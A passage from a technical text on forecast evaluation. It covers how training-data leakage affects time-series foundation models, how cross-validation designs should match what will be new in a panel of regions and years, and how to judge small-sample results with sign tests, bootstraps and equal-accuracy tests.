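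It is uncertain how much leakage inflates scores. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a finding by Meyer and colleagues that an overlap of just 0.1 percent can change a percentage error by 8 to 29 points. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, found a much smaller effect in a model already in use. They compared Chronos's forecasts for US rain gauges whose daily records were in its training files with its forecasts for nearby gauges whose records were not, over the same years. The gauges in the training data were harder to forecast. After adjusting for this, they put any advantage from having a gauge's record in the training data at less than 5.2 percent of the forecasting loss, or less than 5.7 percent if nearby gauges are not treated as independent.

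To find out why the effect was small, the researchers added copies of series to the training data of several models and continued the training. Forecasts of an added series improved detectably after 8 to 80 exposures, depending on the model, except in Moirai, which showed no effect after 320. The researchers estimate that each day of the rain records appeared in only about one excerpt during Chronos's original training. Well-known benchmark series held in several public archives may have appeared more often. The study covers one family of models and one variable, and both groups of gauges share the general weather patterns in the training data.

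Yang and colleagues also show why a drop in accuracy on newer data does not measure leakage. Rainfall after June 2024 was easier to forecast than rainfall in 2010–2014, by about twice the size of the effect they were trying to measure, so comparing accuracy on old and new data would mostly have measured how the weather had changed.

### Tests on data from after the training

A cleaner test uses only outcomes from after the model was trained. Ebrahim and colleagues forecast 101 US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, using the previous 20 years as history. AutoARIMA had the lowest average scaled error, 0.540, against 0.556 for TiRex and 0.607 for TimesFM-3, though the differences were not statistically significant. A few series raised TimesFM-3's average error, including short-term interest rates, which it forecast would keep falling steeply after the cuts of 2024.

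Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, tested 13 methods on data from January 2026 onwards. The table gives scaled errors for two foundation models and two classical methods. Theta is a form of exponential smoothing with a trend.

| Data | Chronos-2 | TimesFM-2.5 | AutoARIMA | Theta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 0.734 | 0.695 | 0.928 | 0.961 |
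| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 1.106 | 1.089 | 1.505 | 1.499 |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 0.620 | 0.621 | 0.853 | 0.746 |
| Weather, hourly | 1.043 | 1.073 | 1.191 | 1.280 |
| Air quality, hourly | 0.895 | 0.903 | 1.024 | 1.120 |
| Danish electricity, hourly | 1.155 | 1.201 | 1.183 | 1.045 |
| Exchange rates, daily | 2.390 | 2.400 | 2.502 | 2.448 |

The foundation models ranked first on five of the seven groups. Theta ranked first on electricity, but its lead was not statistically clear. On exchange rates, no method was detectably better than any other.

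The largest gains were on Wikipedia page views, which make up most of the data Google used to train TimesFM. No model could have been trained on the 2026 page views, but a model could have learned how such series typically behave from years of earlier ones. In rankings of the pre-trained models alone, the TimesFM models were on average 0.53 places ahead of the Chronos models on Wikipedia and only 0.09 places ahead elsewhere. Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that testing on data from after a model's training ensures that it has not memorised the outcomes, but not that it is unfamiliar with the subject. Their evidence is limited to one familiar subject, and TimesFM may suit series with sudden bursts for reasons other than familiarity.

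Moghadasi and Ghaderi say that every model in their comparison was released before the test period, but Google released TimesFM-3 in August 2026. Its release date therefore doesn't rule out leakage, as those of TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 do, but leakage is unlikely because the documented sources of its training data end in 2023.

#### Live benchmarks

A live benchmark goes further by collecting every forecast before the outcome exists, as *TS-Arena* does. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is another live benchmark, built from public data on subjects from river levels to cryptocurrency prices. It scores a model only on outcomes published after the model joined, so neither the model nor its developers can have had access to them. This also excludes indirect leaks of the bus-and-metro kind, because the training data cannot include related series from the same dates.

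Wen and colleagues compared eight foundation models with four classical methods on the ten datasets with complete records. TimesFM-2.5 had the best average rank by squared error (3.30), and ARIMA had the best among the classical methods (7.45). Seven of the foundation models ranked ahead of every classical method, but the eighth, Toto, came last of all twelve, with an average rank of 10.70.

For forecasts of the whole range of outcomes, the models ranked very differently in the live test than on three fixed benchmarks. Chronos-2 led all three benchmarks but was near the bottom of the foundation models in the live test, where Moirai-2.0 came first. Wen and colleagues take this as evidence that fixed benchmarks don't measure how models cope with changing conditions. Data leakage in the fixed benchmarks could also explain the difference, as could chance, since the live ranking rests on ten datasets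 and the leading model changed from week to week.

It also looks odd that TimesFM-2.5 ranked first on squared error in the live results but behind ARIMA on the range of outcomes. In Ebrahim and colleagues' simulations, its 80 percent ranges contained the outcome 81 percent of the time, which suggests its ranges are not generally faulty.

Live testing is slow when the data are yearly. Moghadasi and Ghaderi could score their forecasts of monthly page views only eight months ahead, because only eight complete months had passed since their test began. For the 12 regions, a live test would add one outcome per region per year, and the same shock would affect all 12. If statistical offices publish the regions' past rates, those rates may be in a foundation model's training data, so holding back the last two years would not guarantee a fair test. A safer test would use a version of the model released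 before those two years began.

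## Testing on new periods, new units or both

A test shows how well a model will forecast only if the held-back cases are new to the model in the same way as the cases it will be used to forecast. After a random split of a table of regions by years, the training data usually contain other years for the same region and other regions for the same year as each held-back case, so neither the region nor the year is new.

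The use of the forecast should therefore decide the design of the test:

1. Write down what will be new (a year, a region or both), how many years ahead the forecast reaches, and which figures will be available on the day of the forecast.
2. Work out what different rows have in common, such as a region's level or a year's shock.
3. Hold back whole years, whole regions or both, so that the training data contain nothing about the new year or region.
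4. Carry out every step that learns from data, such as scaling or choosing settings, on the training data alone.
5. Run the baselines through the same test.
6. Fit the chosen method to all the data before using it.

Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, recommend a similar order of steps for ecologists. They advise measuring how similar rows are in the raw data as well as in a model's errors, because a model that has overfitted patterns shared between rows leaves errors that look independent even though the rows are not.

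### One model under five tests

Suppose a model for the unemployment data adds three estimates: the overall level, the region's difference from it, and the year's difference from it. The model sets the difference to zero for any region or year that is not in the training data.

Cross-validation splits the data into parts, called folds, holds back each fold in turn and averages the test errors. The table shows how this model would do on the 12 regions and 10 years under five designs. The last column gives the model's expected error when it is fitted to all the available data and then used in the way each design imitates.

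| Design | Fits | Training rows per fit | Forecasts in total | Expected test error | Use it imitates, and the error there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random five-fold | 5 | 96 | 120 | 1.3 | One missing value in the table: 1.2 |
| Leave one region out | 12 | 110 | 120 | 5.5 | New region, known year: 5.4 |
| Leave one year out | 10 | 108 | 120 | 2.2 | Known region, new year: 2.2 |
| Roll forward from year 6 | 5 | 60 to 108 | 60 | 2.3 | Known region, new year: 2.2 |
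| New region and new year | 60 | 55 to 99 | 60 | 6.5 | New region, new year: 6.4 |

Each design slightly overstates the error for the use it tests, because each fit has fewer rows than the final model will have. Much larger mistakes come from choosing a design that doesn't match how the model will be used.

#### Random five-fold

This design splits the 120 rows at random into five groups of 24. Each fit trains on four groups and tests on the fifth. On average, about nine of the other 11 regions still have their value for the test row's year in the training data, so the model can estimate that year's shock. That is fair if the task is to fill a gap in the table. But when forecasters predict year 11, they don't yet have any region's rate for that year, so the shock is leakage (information that the model would not have in real use). The test gives an error of 1.3, about 40 percent below the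 true figure of 2.2.

It also misleads the forecaster about which model to use. A region's own average has an error of about 2.3 in the same test, so adding the year's distance seems to cut the error by almost half, but the two models make identical forecasts for year 11.

A national predictor can have the same effect as including a separate number for each year, which few forecasters would do. The interest rate, for example, has one value per year, so a flexible model can use it as a label for the year.

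Neighbouring years are another source of leakage. For a year in the middle of the record, the training data include the same region's values for both the year before and the year after about 65 percent of the time. In the version of the data where each region's rate follows a random walk with yearly steps of variance 1, a method that fills a missing year with the average of the years on either side has an expected squared error of 0.5. When the same method forecasts year 11, it can use only year 10, and its expected squared error is 1.0.

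#### Leave one region out

Here the forecaster makes 12 fits, each on 110 rows from 11 regions, and tests each on the ten rows of the remaining region. This test suits the statistical office that wants to estimate past unemployment in a thirteenth region. Each fit uses the other regions' rates from every year, including years after the one being estimated. The office would have those figures too, so this is not leakage.

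Training on other regions' data from the test year becomes leakage if the aim is to forecast the thirteenth region's rate in year 11. The test then understates the error by about 15 percent (5.5 against 6.4). For the 12 known regions, the test overstates the error, giving 5.5 instead of 2.2, because it withholds each region's own history.

#### Leave one year out

This design fits the model ten times, each time on 108 rows, and tests it on the 12 rows of the year left out. The training data contain no region's value for that year, so they don't reveal its shock. They do include later years, which is harmless in the invented data because levels are fixed and each year's shock is independent of the others. If rates drift, the design understates the error, and the method that averages the years on either side would again look twice as accurate as it is.

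#### Rolling forward

To imitate yearly forecasting, the forecaster trains on years 1 to 5 and forecasts year 6, then trains on years 1 to 6 and forecasts year 7, and so on up to year 10. Forecasters call this a rolling-origin test. The training data grow from 60 to 108 rows, and the five rounds produce 60 forecasts. *lassopack* (2019), a paper on software for fitting penalised regressions, also describes a fixed-window version, which drops the oldest year each time it adds a new one. With a five-year window, every fit has 60 rows.

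The model should forecast as far ahead in the test as it will in use. For forecasts three years ahead, a model trained on years 1 to 5 should forecast year 8. Ten years of data then allow only three rounds, or 36 forecasts. If the statistical office publishes its figures a year late, the test should include the same delay.

Rolling forward keeps later years out of the training data, provided that the forecaster also prepares the data using only the years before each test year. The forecaster's knowledge of later years can still influence the choice of model, however the data are split. For example, someone who remembers a recession in year 8 may choose a model that handles recessions well.

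The design tends to overstate error because the early rounds have little training data. The effect is small when the forecast is a region's own average, but it grows with the complexity of the model. Suppose each region has its own regression, with an intercept and one predictor from the previous year. In the first round, each regression is fitted to only four pairs of years. If the predictor's values are independent and normally distributed, the expected squared error averages 1.73 times the noise variance over the five rounds, compared with 1.30 times for a model fitted to all nine pairs. Starting the test later reduces the overstatement but leaves fewer forecasts, and even the 60 forecasts here cover only five yearly shocks.

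#### New region and new year

To test on a new region and a new year together, the forecaster removes one region completely, trains on the earlier years of the other 11, and forecasts one year's value for the missing region. Each fit uses 55 to 99 training rows, and covering 12 regions and five years takes 60 fits. Nothing leaks from the region or the year being forecast. This design suits an office that wants to forecast unemployment in a region without records. For the 12 known regions, it would overstate the error almost threefold.

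A model that uses last year's rate as a predictor needs that rate for the held-back region too. If the rate would be available in real use, the forecaster can supply it and still keep the region out of the fitting. The test then checks whether coefficients estimated from other regions also predict well in this one.

### Choosing settings in an inner loop

Forecasters must choose many models' settings, such as the strength of a shrinkage penalty or the number of past years to use. Trying several settings on the test data and reporting the lowest error makes the model look more accurate than it is, as happened when Bolhuis and Rayner chose the size of their country pools. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, calculate that if 50 classifiers were each right 86 percent of the time and their scores on the same 200 cases were independent, the highest score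 would average 91.2 percent.

Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing the settings in an inner test that uses only the training data of the outer one. With the rolling design, it works as follows:

1. Set year 6 aside and keep years 1 to 5 for training.
2. Within those five years, forecast year 4 from years 1 to 3, and year 5 from years 1 to 4, using every candidate setting.
3. Take the setting with the lowest average error, refit the model on years 1 to 5, and forecast year 6 once.
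4. Add year 6 to the training data and repeat the whole process for year 7, and so on up to year 10.

With ten candidate settings, this takes 200 inner fits and five refits, although many of the inner fits repeat across rounds. The selected setting may change between rounds, so the average error for years 6 to 10 measures the whole procedure, including the choice of settings, rather than one particular model. To forecast year 11, the forecaster repeats the selection using all ten years.

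The inner test should hold back data in the same way as the outer one. If the outer test left out one region but the inner test split the remaining rows at random, the inner test would favour settings that estimate each known region's level closely, which doesn't help with a new region. Baygin and colleagues warn that this can happen even when the outer test is sound.

In the first round above, the choice of setting rests on only two years of data, so it is partly luck. Five settings with four possible values each make 1,024 combinations, far too many to compare on so little data. A forecaster who fixes everything before seeing the data doesn't need the inner loop.

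### Preparing the data inside each fold

Forecasters often prepare a whole table before splitting it into training and test rows. If they estimate anything from the full table during preparation, the test rows influence the training rows. Three common preparation steps show how much this can matter.

*Scaling.* Suppose the forecaster subtracts each region's ten-year average from its rates, then tests a model that always forecasts zero. The expected squared error for year 10 is 1.8, the same as the in-sample error, because the average includes year 10. With an average of only the first nine years, the error is 2.2.

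*Selecting predictors.* Suppose a forecaster has 100 national indicators, none of them related to unemployment. Over ten years, the best of them would typically explain about 60 percent of the variance in the yearly average unemployment rate by chance. If the forecaster picks this indicator using all ten years and only then leaves out one year at a time, the choice already depends on every test year, and the test would probably show a strong relationship that does not exist. Choosing the indicator again each time, using only the nine remaining years, prevents this.

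Filling gaps in the data can leak future values into a forecast. Suppose rates follow a random walk whose yearly changes have variance 1, and a region's figure for year 5 is missing. If the forecaster fills the gap with the average of years 4 and 6, then forecasts no change from year 5 to year 6, the forecast already includes half of year 6's value. Its expected squared error is 0.5. A forecast using only earlier data would carry forward the value from year 4, with an expected squared error of 2.0.

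A step that takes no information from the data, such as taking logarithms or converting units of measurement, can safely come before the split. Choosing which units to study does take information from the data if the choice depends on outcomes. Farmer and Lafond's study had this weakness because they selected technologies whose costs had fallen over the whole record.

### How much the design can change the result

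Baygin and colleagues compare flawed and sound designs in a series of medical examples. The scores are the percentage of cases that a model classifies correctly:

| Flawed design | Sound design | Flawed score | Sound score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select predictors using all cases | Select them within each training set | 93.3 | 51.7 |
| Split brain recordings at random | Keep each person's recordings together | 97.0 | 71.0 |
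| Split eye scans at random | Keep both of a patient's eyes together | 95.0 | 81.5 |
| Mix three hospitals in every fold | Leave one hospital out | 93.0 | 76.7 |
| Scale using all cases | Scale using each training set | 88.3 | 82.5 |
| Choose among 50 models on the test set | Test the chosen model once on new cases | 92.0 | 86.0 |

Baygin and colleagues chose the numbers of right and wrong answers in these teaching examples, so the table shows how each mistake works but not how large its effect usually is. The example with predictors has 60 cases with random labels and 10,000 predictors of random noise, so a correctly measured score must be near 50 percent. The average for the three hospitals also combines very different scores of 89, 80 and 61 percent, each from leaving out one hospital.

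One simulation tested whether using more folds gives a better estimate. It used 100 generated datasets of 80 independent cases, and accuracy was estimated both by leaving out one case at a time and by ten-fold cross-validation. Leaving out one case at a time gave estimates that varied slightly less between datasets for a stable linear classifier (a standard deviation of 5.5 points against 6.0), but more for an unstable decision tree (8.8 against 7.5). The two methods gave almost the same average estimates, although leaving out one case at a time took eight times as many fits.

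Roberts and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they knew the true error or the true model in their simulations. In one, they created 50 imaginary species whose body mass depended on latitude, with closely related species deviating from the curve in similar ways. In each of 100 runs, they used several methods to select among eight curves of increasing complexity. Random cross-validation, ordinary AIC and plain leave-one-out found the correct form in only 12 to 18 percent of runs, and mostly selected curves that were too complex. A regression that modelled the relatedness, with AIC as the criterion, did best, at 60 percent. Cross-validation that kept related species together also did well, and estimated the error more accurately than random splits did.

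When a held-back species has close relatives in the training data, a curve that bends to follow the relatives' deviations also predicts the held-back species better. The extra complexity improves the test result but would not help predict an unrelated species. The same reasoning applies to regions and years.

They also used satellite tracking data from 43 female elk in Alberta to model which habitats the animals prefer. When random splits put some positions from every elk in each fold, the model seemed to predict almost perfectly. When they kept each elk's positions in a single fold, performance was lower and varied much more between folds. Performance fell no further when they also grouped elk with overlapping home ranges in the same fold, so in this case the individual animal was the right unit to hold back.

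A held-back block also has to be large enough to give a good estimate of prediction error. In a simulation of species on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, a model's errors resembled each other up to about ten cells apart, and blocks had to be substantially wider than that. Similarly, if a shock to unemployment lasted three years, leaving out one year at a time would keep much of the shock in the training data.

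Larger blocks can also make the test too hard. Roberts and colleagues modelled where Douglas firs grow in western North America and found that accuracy kept falling as the blocks grew, even at distances where the model's errors were no longer correlated. They think the most likely reason is that conditions the model leaves out, such as competing species, diseases and local adaptation, change over long distances. Large blocks can also contain climates that the rest of the data lack, so the model has to extrapolate, but this had only a moderate effect on accuracy. If only one of the 12 regions depends on mining, leaving it out tests how well the model forecasts an unfamiliar economy. The result would understate the model's accuracy for a thirteenth region resembling the other 11, but would be informative for another mining region.

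### When ordinary cross-validation is valid

Rolling forward uses only part of the data for testing, which is a drawback when the record is short. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, show that random cross-validation is a valid alternative for purely autoregressive models, as long as the models' errors are uncorrelated. These models predict a series only from its own past values.

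The reason is clearer if each year is treated as a row, with last year's rate as the predictor and this year's rate as the outcome. If the model includes all the past values that matter, the remaining noise is uncorrelated between neighbouring rows, so training on the neighbours reveals nothing about the noise in the held-back row. If the model omits an important past value, the errors in neighbouring rows are correlated and the leakage returns. The *lassopack* paper concludes that including too many past values is safer than including too few, since a model with too many still has uncorrelated errors.

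In a simulation, Bergmeir and colleagues generated 1,000 series of 200 values from each of three stable processes. Cross-validation estimated the error more accurately than a single test on the last part of the series, provided the model had the correct form.

Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, argues that the method can be biased in small samples even when the errors are uncorrelated. Suppose the held-back year, year 5, has an unusually high rate. That rate is also the predictor for year 6 and influences the years after that, so the coefficients fitted to those later rows can contain a trace of year 5's noise. As with in-sample error, the forecast and the noise are then not independent, so their product need not average to zero. The problem does not arise for the final year, which has no later rows, and it fades as the series gets longer.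 Lusompa proves that the bias exists in general but does not estimate its size, so the result justifies caution with ten yearly values but not rejecting the method.

Changes in the process over time are a more serious problem. *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič, 2019) compared 11 test procedures on 62 real series. For each series, the study used every procedure to estimate a model's error from the first 70 percent of the values, then refitted the model and measured its actual error on the last 30 percent. Cross-validation tended to understate the error, and tests that kept the time order tended to overstate it.

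The best procedure depended on whether the series was stationary, meaning that its average, variance and dependence on the past stay the same over time. On the 31 stationary series, random cross-validation had the best average rank. On the 31 non-stationary series, it was among the worst. The best procedures for those were a single test on the last part of the series and a version that repeats such a test from ten random starting points.

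In *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, Schnaubelt (2019) simulated autoregressive series whose coefficients shifted slowly. Cross-validation gave the most accurate error estimates when the coefficients stayed constant, but its accuracy worsened fastest as the shifts grew. On daily prices of S&P 500 companies from 1990 to 2015, random cross-validation was the worst procedure and those that kept the time order were the best, with a gap of about 10 percent of the estimated error.

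All of these series were much longer than ten values. Cerqueira and colleagues also varied the length of their simulated series from 100 to 3,000 values and found that length had no noticeable effect on the ranking, but that is weak evidence about series of ten values.

With 12 regions, random folds cause a problem that a single series does not have. Even if the autoregressive model is exactly right, the training data would include rows from other regions that were affected by the same yearly shock as the test rows. A reasonable compromise is to leave out all 12 regions' rows for one year at a time. With last year's rate as the predictor, there are nine usable years, so each fit has 96 rows and the test covers nine yearly shocks instead of the five in the rolling design. This is sensible only if the forecaster has good reason to think the process is stable, which ten years of data can hardly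 establish. Otherwise, rolling forward is safer, even though it tends to make complex models look worse than they are.

### Signs of a wrong design

Some warning signs appear without any new data:

- The error rises sharply when the forecaster holds back whole regions or years instead of random rows. The random test was then probably answering an easier question.
- The procedure still beats the baselines after the forecaster shuffles the outcomes and reruns everything, including the selection of predictors. In a panel, it is best to shuffle whole years, so that the 12 regions keep their shared shocks. Guo and colleagues' test with predictors from the wrong dates used the same idea.
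- The most useful predictor has a single value per year or per region, which could be serving as a label.
- The test error keeps falling over successive versions of the model, although no new data have arrived. The forecaster may be fitting the test set by trial and error.
- Large errors occur mainly in held-back regions whose predictors lie outside the range of the training data. The test may then be too hard for the intended use.

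None of these signs is conclusive, but each is a reason to go back to what will be new when someone uses the forecast:

| What will be new | Suitable design | Main weakness with 12 regions and 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a gap in the table) | Random five-fold | Understates the error of forecasting a new year |
| The next year | Roll forward one year at a time | Tests only five yearly shocks and penalises complex models |
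| The next year, if the process is stable | Leave one year out | Understates the error if levels drift |
| A year three years ahead | Roll forward with a three-year horizon | Leaves only 36 forecasts |
| A region, in years already observed | Leave one region out | Tests extrapolation if the region is unusual |
| A region and a year | Remove the region and all later years | Takes 60 fits with 55 to 99 rows each |

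## Judging the result when there are few units

Suppose a rolling test on the unemployment data gives 60 forecasts, five for each of the 12 regions. The model's average squared error is lower than the baseline's in nine regions and higher in three. The forecaster has to decide whether this is a real gain or luck, and the 60 forecasts provide much less evidence than 60 independent forecasts would.

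### Counting wins by region

If the model and the baseline were equally good, each would be equally likely to win in any region, so the number of wins would behave like the number of heads in 12 coin tosses. Of the 4,096 possible sequences, 299 have nine or more heads, a probability of 0.073. Statisticians call this a sign test because it uses only the sign of each region's difference in error.

| Regions won, out of 12 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
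|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of at least this many by luck | 0.194 | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.003 | 0.0002 |

The model needs ten wins to meet the common standard of 0.05. These probabilities are one-sided, because they count only luck in the model's favour. A forecaster who would have been equally interested in a win for the baseline should double them.

Counting forecasts instead of regions would make the same result look much stronger. If the model were closer to the outcome in 45 of the 60 forecasts, also 75 percent, the probability of getting at least that many by coin toss would be about 1 in 15,000. But the five forecasts for a region are not independent, because a model that suits the region's economy will tend to be closer year after year, while one that misjudges the region's usual level will tend to be repeatedly further off.

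The sign test often misses real gains when there are few regions. If a model won in 75 percent of all regions of this kind, a sample of 12 would show the ten or more wins needed for significance at the 5 percent level only 39 percent of the time. The same success rate in a sample of 24 would be much stronger evidence, since the probability of 18 or more wins is only 0.011 if the two models are equally good.

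The test also assumes that the regions are independent, which they are not if they share shocks. Suppose a worthless national indicator makes the model forecast slightly higher rates than the baseline in every region, and the test covers a single year. The model then wins in most regions if the year's shock is upwards and loses in most if it is downwards. In the invented data, the shared shock and the region's own remainder have the same variance, so every number of wins from 0 to 12 is equally likely. The model would win in nine or more regions in 31 percent of such tests, compared with 7 percent if the regions were independent. Testing over several years helps, but even a model that beat the baseline in all five test years would have a sign-test probability of 0.03.

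### How large the gain is

The sign test ignores the size of the differences. To measure the gain, the forecaster should compare the two methods on the same outcomes. If one method forecasts *a*, the other forecasts *b*, and the outcome is *y*, the difference between their squared errors is

(*y* − *a*)² − (*y* − *b*)² = (*b* − *a*) × (2*y* − *a* − *b*)

The term *y*² has cancelled, so noise in the outcome affects the difference between the squared errors only in proportion to the gap between the forecasts. Suppose the noise variance is 2.0, as in the unemployment data, and the forecasts are 0.4 points apart, one on each side of the best possible forecast. Each squared error then has a standard deviation of about 2.9. Their difference has a standard deviation of 1.1 if both methods forecast the same outcome, and 4.1 if they forecast separate ones.

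#### One unusual region

Suppose each region's gain is the baseline's average squared error minus the model's. The model does better in nine regions, with gains of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. In two others, it is worse by 0.1 and 0.3. In the last, a mining region, it is worse by 4.0. The average gain is −0.20, so the baseline is better on average even though the model does better in nine regions. Without the mining region, the average gain would be +0.15.

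Resampling whole regions, a form of the bootstrap, shows how much the average depends on a few of them:

1. Draw 12 regions at random from the 12, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all. Keep all of a region's forecasts together.
2. Calculate the average gain for this draw.
3. Repeat thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the averages.

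Here the range runs from about −0.9 to +0.2. The model comes out ahead in 35 percent of the draws, almost exactly those that leave out the mining region. The data are therefore not enough to determine which method has the lower average error for regions of this kind, because that depends on how common mining regions are among them.

Deleting the mining region after seeing the result would be a mistake unless the forecaster will never need to forecast such a region. Reporting the average, the number of wins and the worst region is better. Pick and Timmermann point out that forecasters can reasonably want different things from a panel. One may want a low average error, another may want to avoid a very poor forecast for any single unit, and the ranking of methods is likely to depend on that choice. In this example, the model is better for a typical region, but the baseline is safer.

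With only 12 units, the bootstrap range is also somewhat too narrow. Even when the gains follow a normal distribution, it is about 15 percent narrower than the standard interval for a small sample.

#### More years or more regions

Suppose that a model's true gain varies between regions with a standard deviation of 1, and that each region's gain in a single year also contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 2. The variance of the average gain is then 1/*R* + 4/(*R* × *Y*), for *R* regions and *Y* test years:

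| Regions | Test years | Forecasts | Standard error of the average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 60 | 0.39 |
| 12 | 10 | 120 | 0.34 |
| 12 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.29 |
| 24 | 5 | 120 | 0.27 |

For claims about regions in general, doubling the number of regions reduces the uncertainty more than adding any number of years for the same 12. If the forecaster cares only about these 12, the variation between them does not count as uncertainty. The number of test years is then the main limit, because all the regions share each year's shock.

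### Two examples of resampling

Erdil and Sevilla compared a partially pooled model of speedrunning records with a forecast of no improvement on 1,481 later records from 25 categories. They resampled the forecasts individually and reported a probability of 10⁻⁵ that the model's advantage was due to chance. But each category contributed about 59 forecasts on average, all made with the same fitted values of α and β, so a model that suits a category can forecast many of its records well.

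The 250 forecasts for the 11th to 20th records, a small part of the data, also account for about two thirds or more of the baseline's total squared error. The model probably beats the baseline, since it was more accurate in almost every case and the baseline was certain to be wrong, but the p-value of 10⁻⁵ overstates the evidence. Resampling the 25 categories would be a fairer test. So would counting wins by category, where 18 or more wins out of 25 would have a probability of 0.02 by chance.

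The advantage over the moving average had a 0.15 probability of being due to chance, even when they resampled individual forecasts. Resampling categories would probably have made that probability larger. In their test of records eight weeks ahead, each category had up to 31 starting points, and the eight-week periods could overlap, so one broken record could count in several forecasts. Their test on 254 machine-learning benchmarks doesn't have this problem because it had one forecast per benchmark.

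In *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026) resampled whole datasets to compare their pre-trained forecasting model with three leading ones, Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and Timer-S1. Some of the 97 test cases in the GIFT-Eval benchmark use the same data with different horizons, so the team grouped the cases into 55 clusters and resampled the clusters 10,000 times, using the same resample for both models in each comparison.

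The models' errors on two measures were compared using six ratios. All six 95 percent intervals included 1, so the benchmark could not distinguish the models' accuracy. For example, the new model's scaled error was 1.013 times that of Chronos-2, with an interval from 0.987 to 1.041. Each model ranked first on some cases and near the bottom on others.

On a second benchmark, TIME, some differences were clearer. Seven of the 14 intervals excluded 1, including both that compared the new model with Timer-S1. In another of the seven, a version trained on more varied data narrowly beat TimesFM-2.5, with an interval from 0.965 to 0.998. The researchers did not adjust the intervals for the number of comparisons. If all the models were equally good, about one interval in 20 would exclude 1 by chance, so the narrow win is weak evidence. They also trained each version only once, so the intervals do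 not include variation between training runs.

### Why cross-validation error bars are too narrow

People often calculate the error bar on a cross-validation result by dividing the standard deviation of the test errors by the square root of their number. This wrongly assumes that the errors are independent. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) explain in *Cross-validation* that every case is used for both training and testing. An unusual case raises its own test error and distorts the models fitted to predict the other folds. Errors in the same fold are also related because they come from the same fitted model.

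Even weak correlation between test errors matters when there are many of them. The design-effect formula for grouped data applies here, with all the test errors as a single group. In one simulation, Bates and colleagues predicted a yes-or-no outcome from 1,000 predictors with 90 cases. The true variance was about 2.65 times the usual estimate, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.019. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10 percent of the time missed it 31 percent of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times wider.

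The forecaster can't correct this by estimating the correlation from the same errors. Bates and colleagues cite a proof by Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) that a single run of cross-validation gives no unbiased estimate of its own variance. Their remedy is a procedure they call nested cross-validation, which is different from the inner loop for choosing settings that has the same name:

1. Hold out one fold and run cross-validation on the remaining folds.
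2. Compare the resulting estimate with the average error on the held-out fold, using a model fitted to all the remaining folds.
3. The gap between the two reflects both the inaccuracy of cross-validation and the luck of the held-out fold. Estimate the second part from the spread of the held-out errors and subtract it from the squared gap.
4. Repeat for every fold and for many random ways of dividing the data.

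In many of the examples tested, intervals from nested cross-validation contained the true error about as often as they should. A single pass with ten folds takes 100 fits, and the method needs many passes. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) proposes a quicker calculation for penalized regression models. Nested cross-validation assumes independent cases, so with 12 regions it would have to hold out whole regions, leaving few to estimate anything from.

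Bates and colleagues also show that, for a least-squares model with normal noise, cross-validation estimates the method's average error over many samples of the same kind, rather than the error of the particular fitted model, which is what most people think it estimates. The fitted model's true error depends on its coefficients, while the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals (the gaps between the outcomes and the fitted values). With normal noise, the coefficients and residuals are independent once the predictor values are fixed, so the cross-validation result is unrelated to whether the sample happened to give good or bad coefficients. If two forecasters had the same predictor values but different outcomes, each could estimate their own model's error just as well from the other's cross-validation result.

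#### How wide the bars should be

Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, gives approximate error bars for the accuracy of a model that sorts cases into two equally common classes. About 5 percent of results fall above the upper limit and 5 percent below the lower one:

| Number of cases | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error bar, in percentage points | ±15 | ±10 | ±6 | ±3 |

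These figures come partly from simulations in which the true accuracy, measured on 10,000 new cases, was 75 percent, and partly from brain-imaging data. Chance alone would give an error of ±7 points with 100 cases, and the rest of the error comes from refitting the model and from correlation between cases. Varoquaux found that error bars based on the spread of scores across folds were at most 70 percent as wide as they should be.

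A public competition to diagnose schizophrenia from brain scans showed similar uncertainty. Its organisers scored every entry on two separate groups of 30 and 28 people, and an entry's two scores often differed by up to 15 points. Varoquaux's table is for classification, so it does not apply directly to squared errors, but the error bars would be even wider for cases as closely related as the 12 regions' rates in one year.

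### Tests of equal accuracy

Economists usually compare two forecasting methods with a test by Diebold and Mariano (1995). Pick and Timmermann describe a version for panel data:

1. For each test year, calculate the average difference in squared error between the two methods over all regions.
2. Average these yearly differences.
3. Divide the result by its standard error, estimated from how much the yearly differences vary, with an allowance for correlation between neighbouring years.
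4. If the methods are equally accurate and there are many years, this ratio follows a normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is evidence of a real difference.

Shared shocks cause no problem here because the first step reduces each year to one number. But in the rolling test, that step also reduces 60 forecasts to five numbers, which is too few to rely on the normal distribution. Even if the yearly differences were independent and normally distributed, two equally accurate methods would give a ratio beyond ±1.96 about 12 percent of the time, rather than the intended 5 percent. The correct limit for five numbers is ±2.78. Five numbers are also too few to estimate the correlation between neighbouring years.

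Another version, by Qu and colleagues (2024), divides the units into groups and compares the average difference with its variation between groups. With four groups of three regions, the limit would be ±3.18. It works if the groups are nearly independent, but regions in one country are not.

With so few years or groups, a test will often miss a real difference between two methods, so a non-significant result does not show that they are equally accurate. An interval for the size of the difference is more useful because it shows how large a gain or loss is still consistent with the data.

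#### An interval for pooled against separate fits

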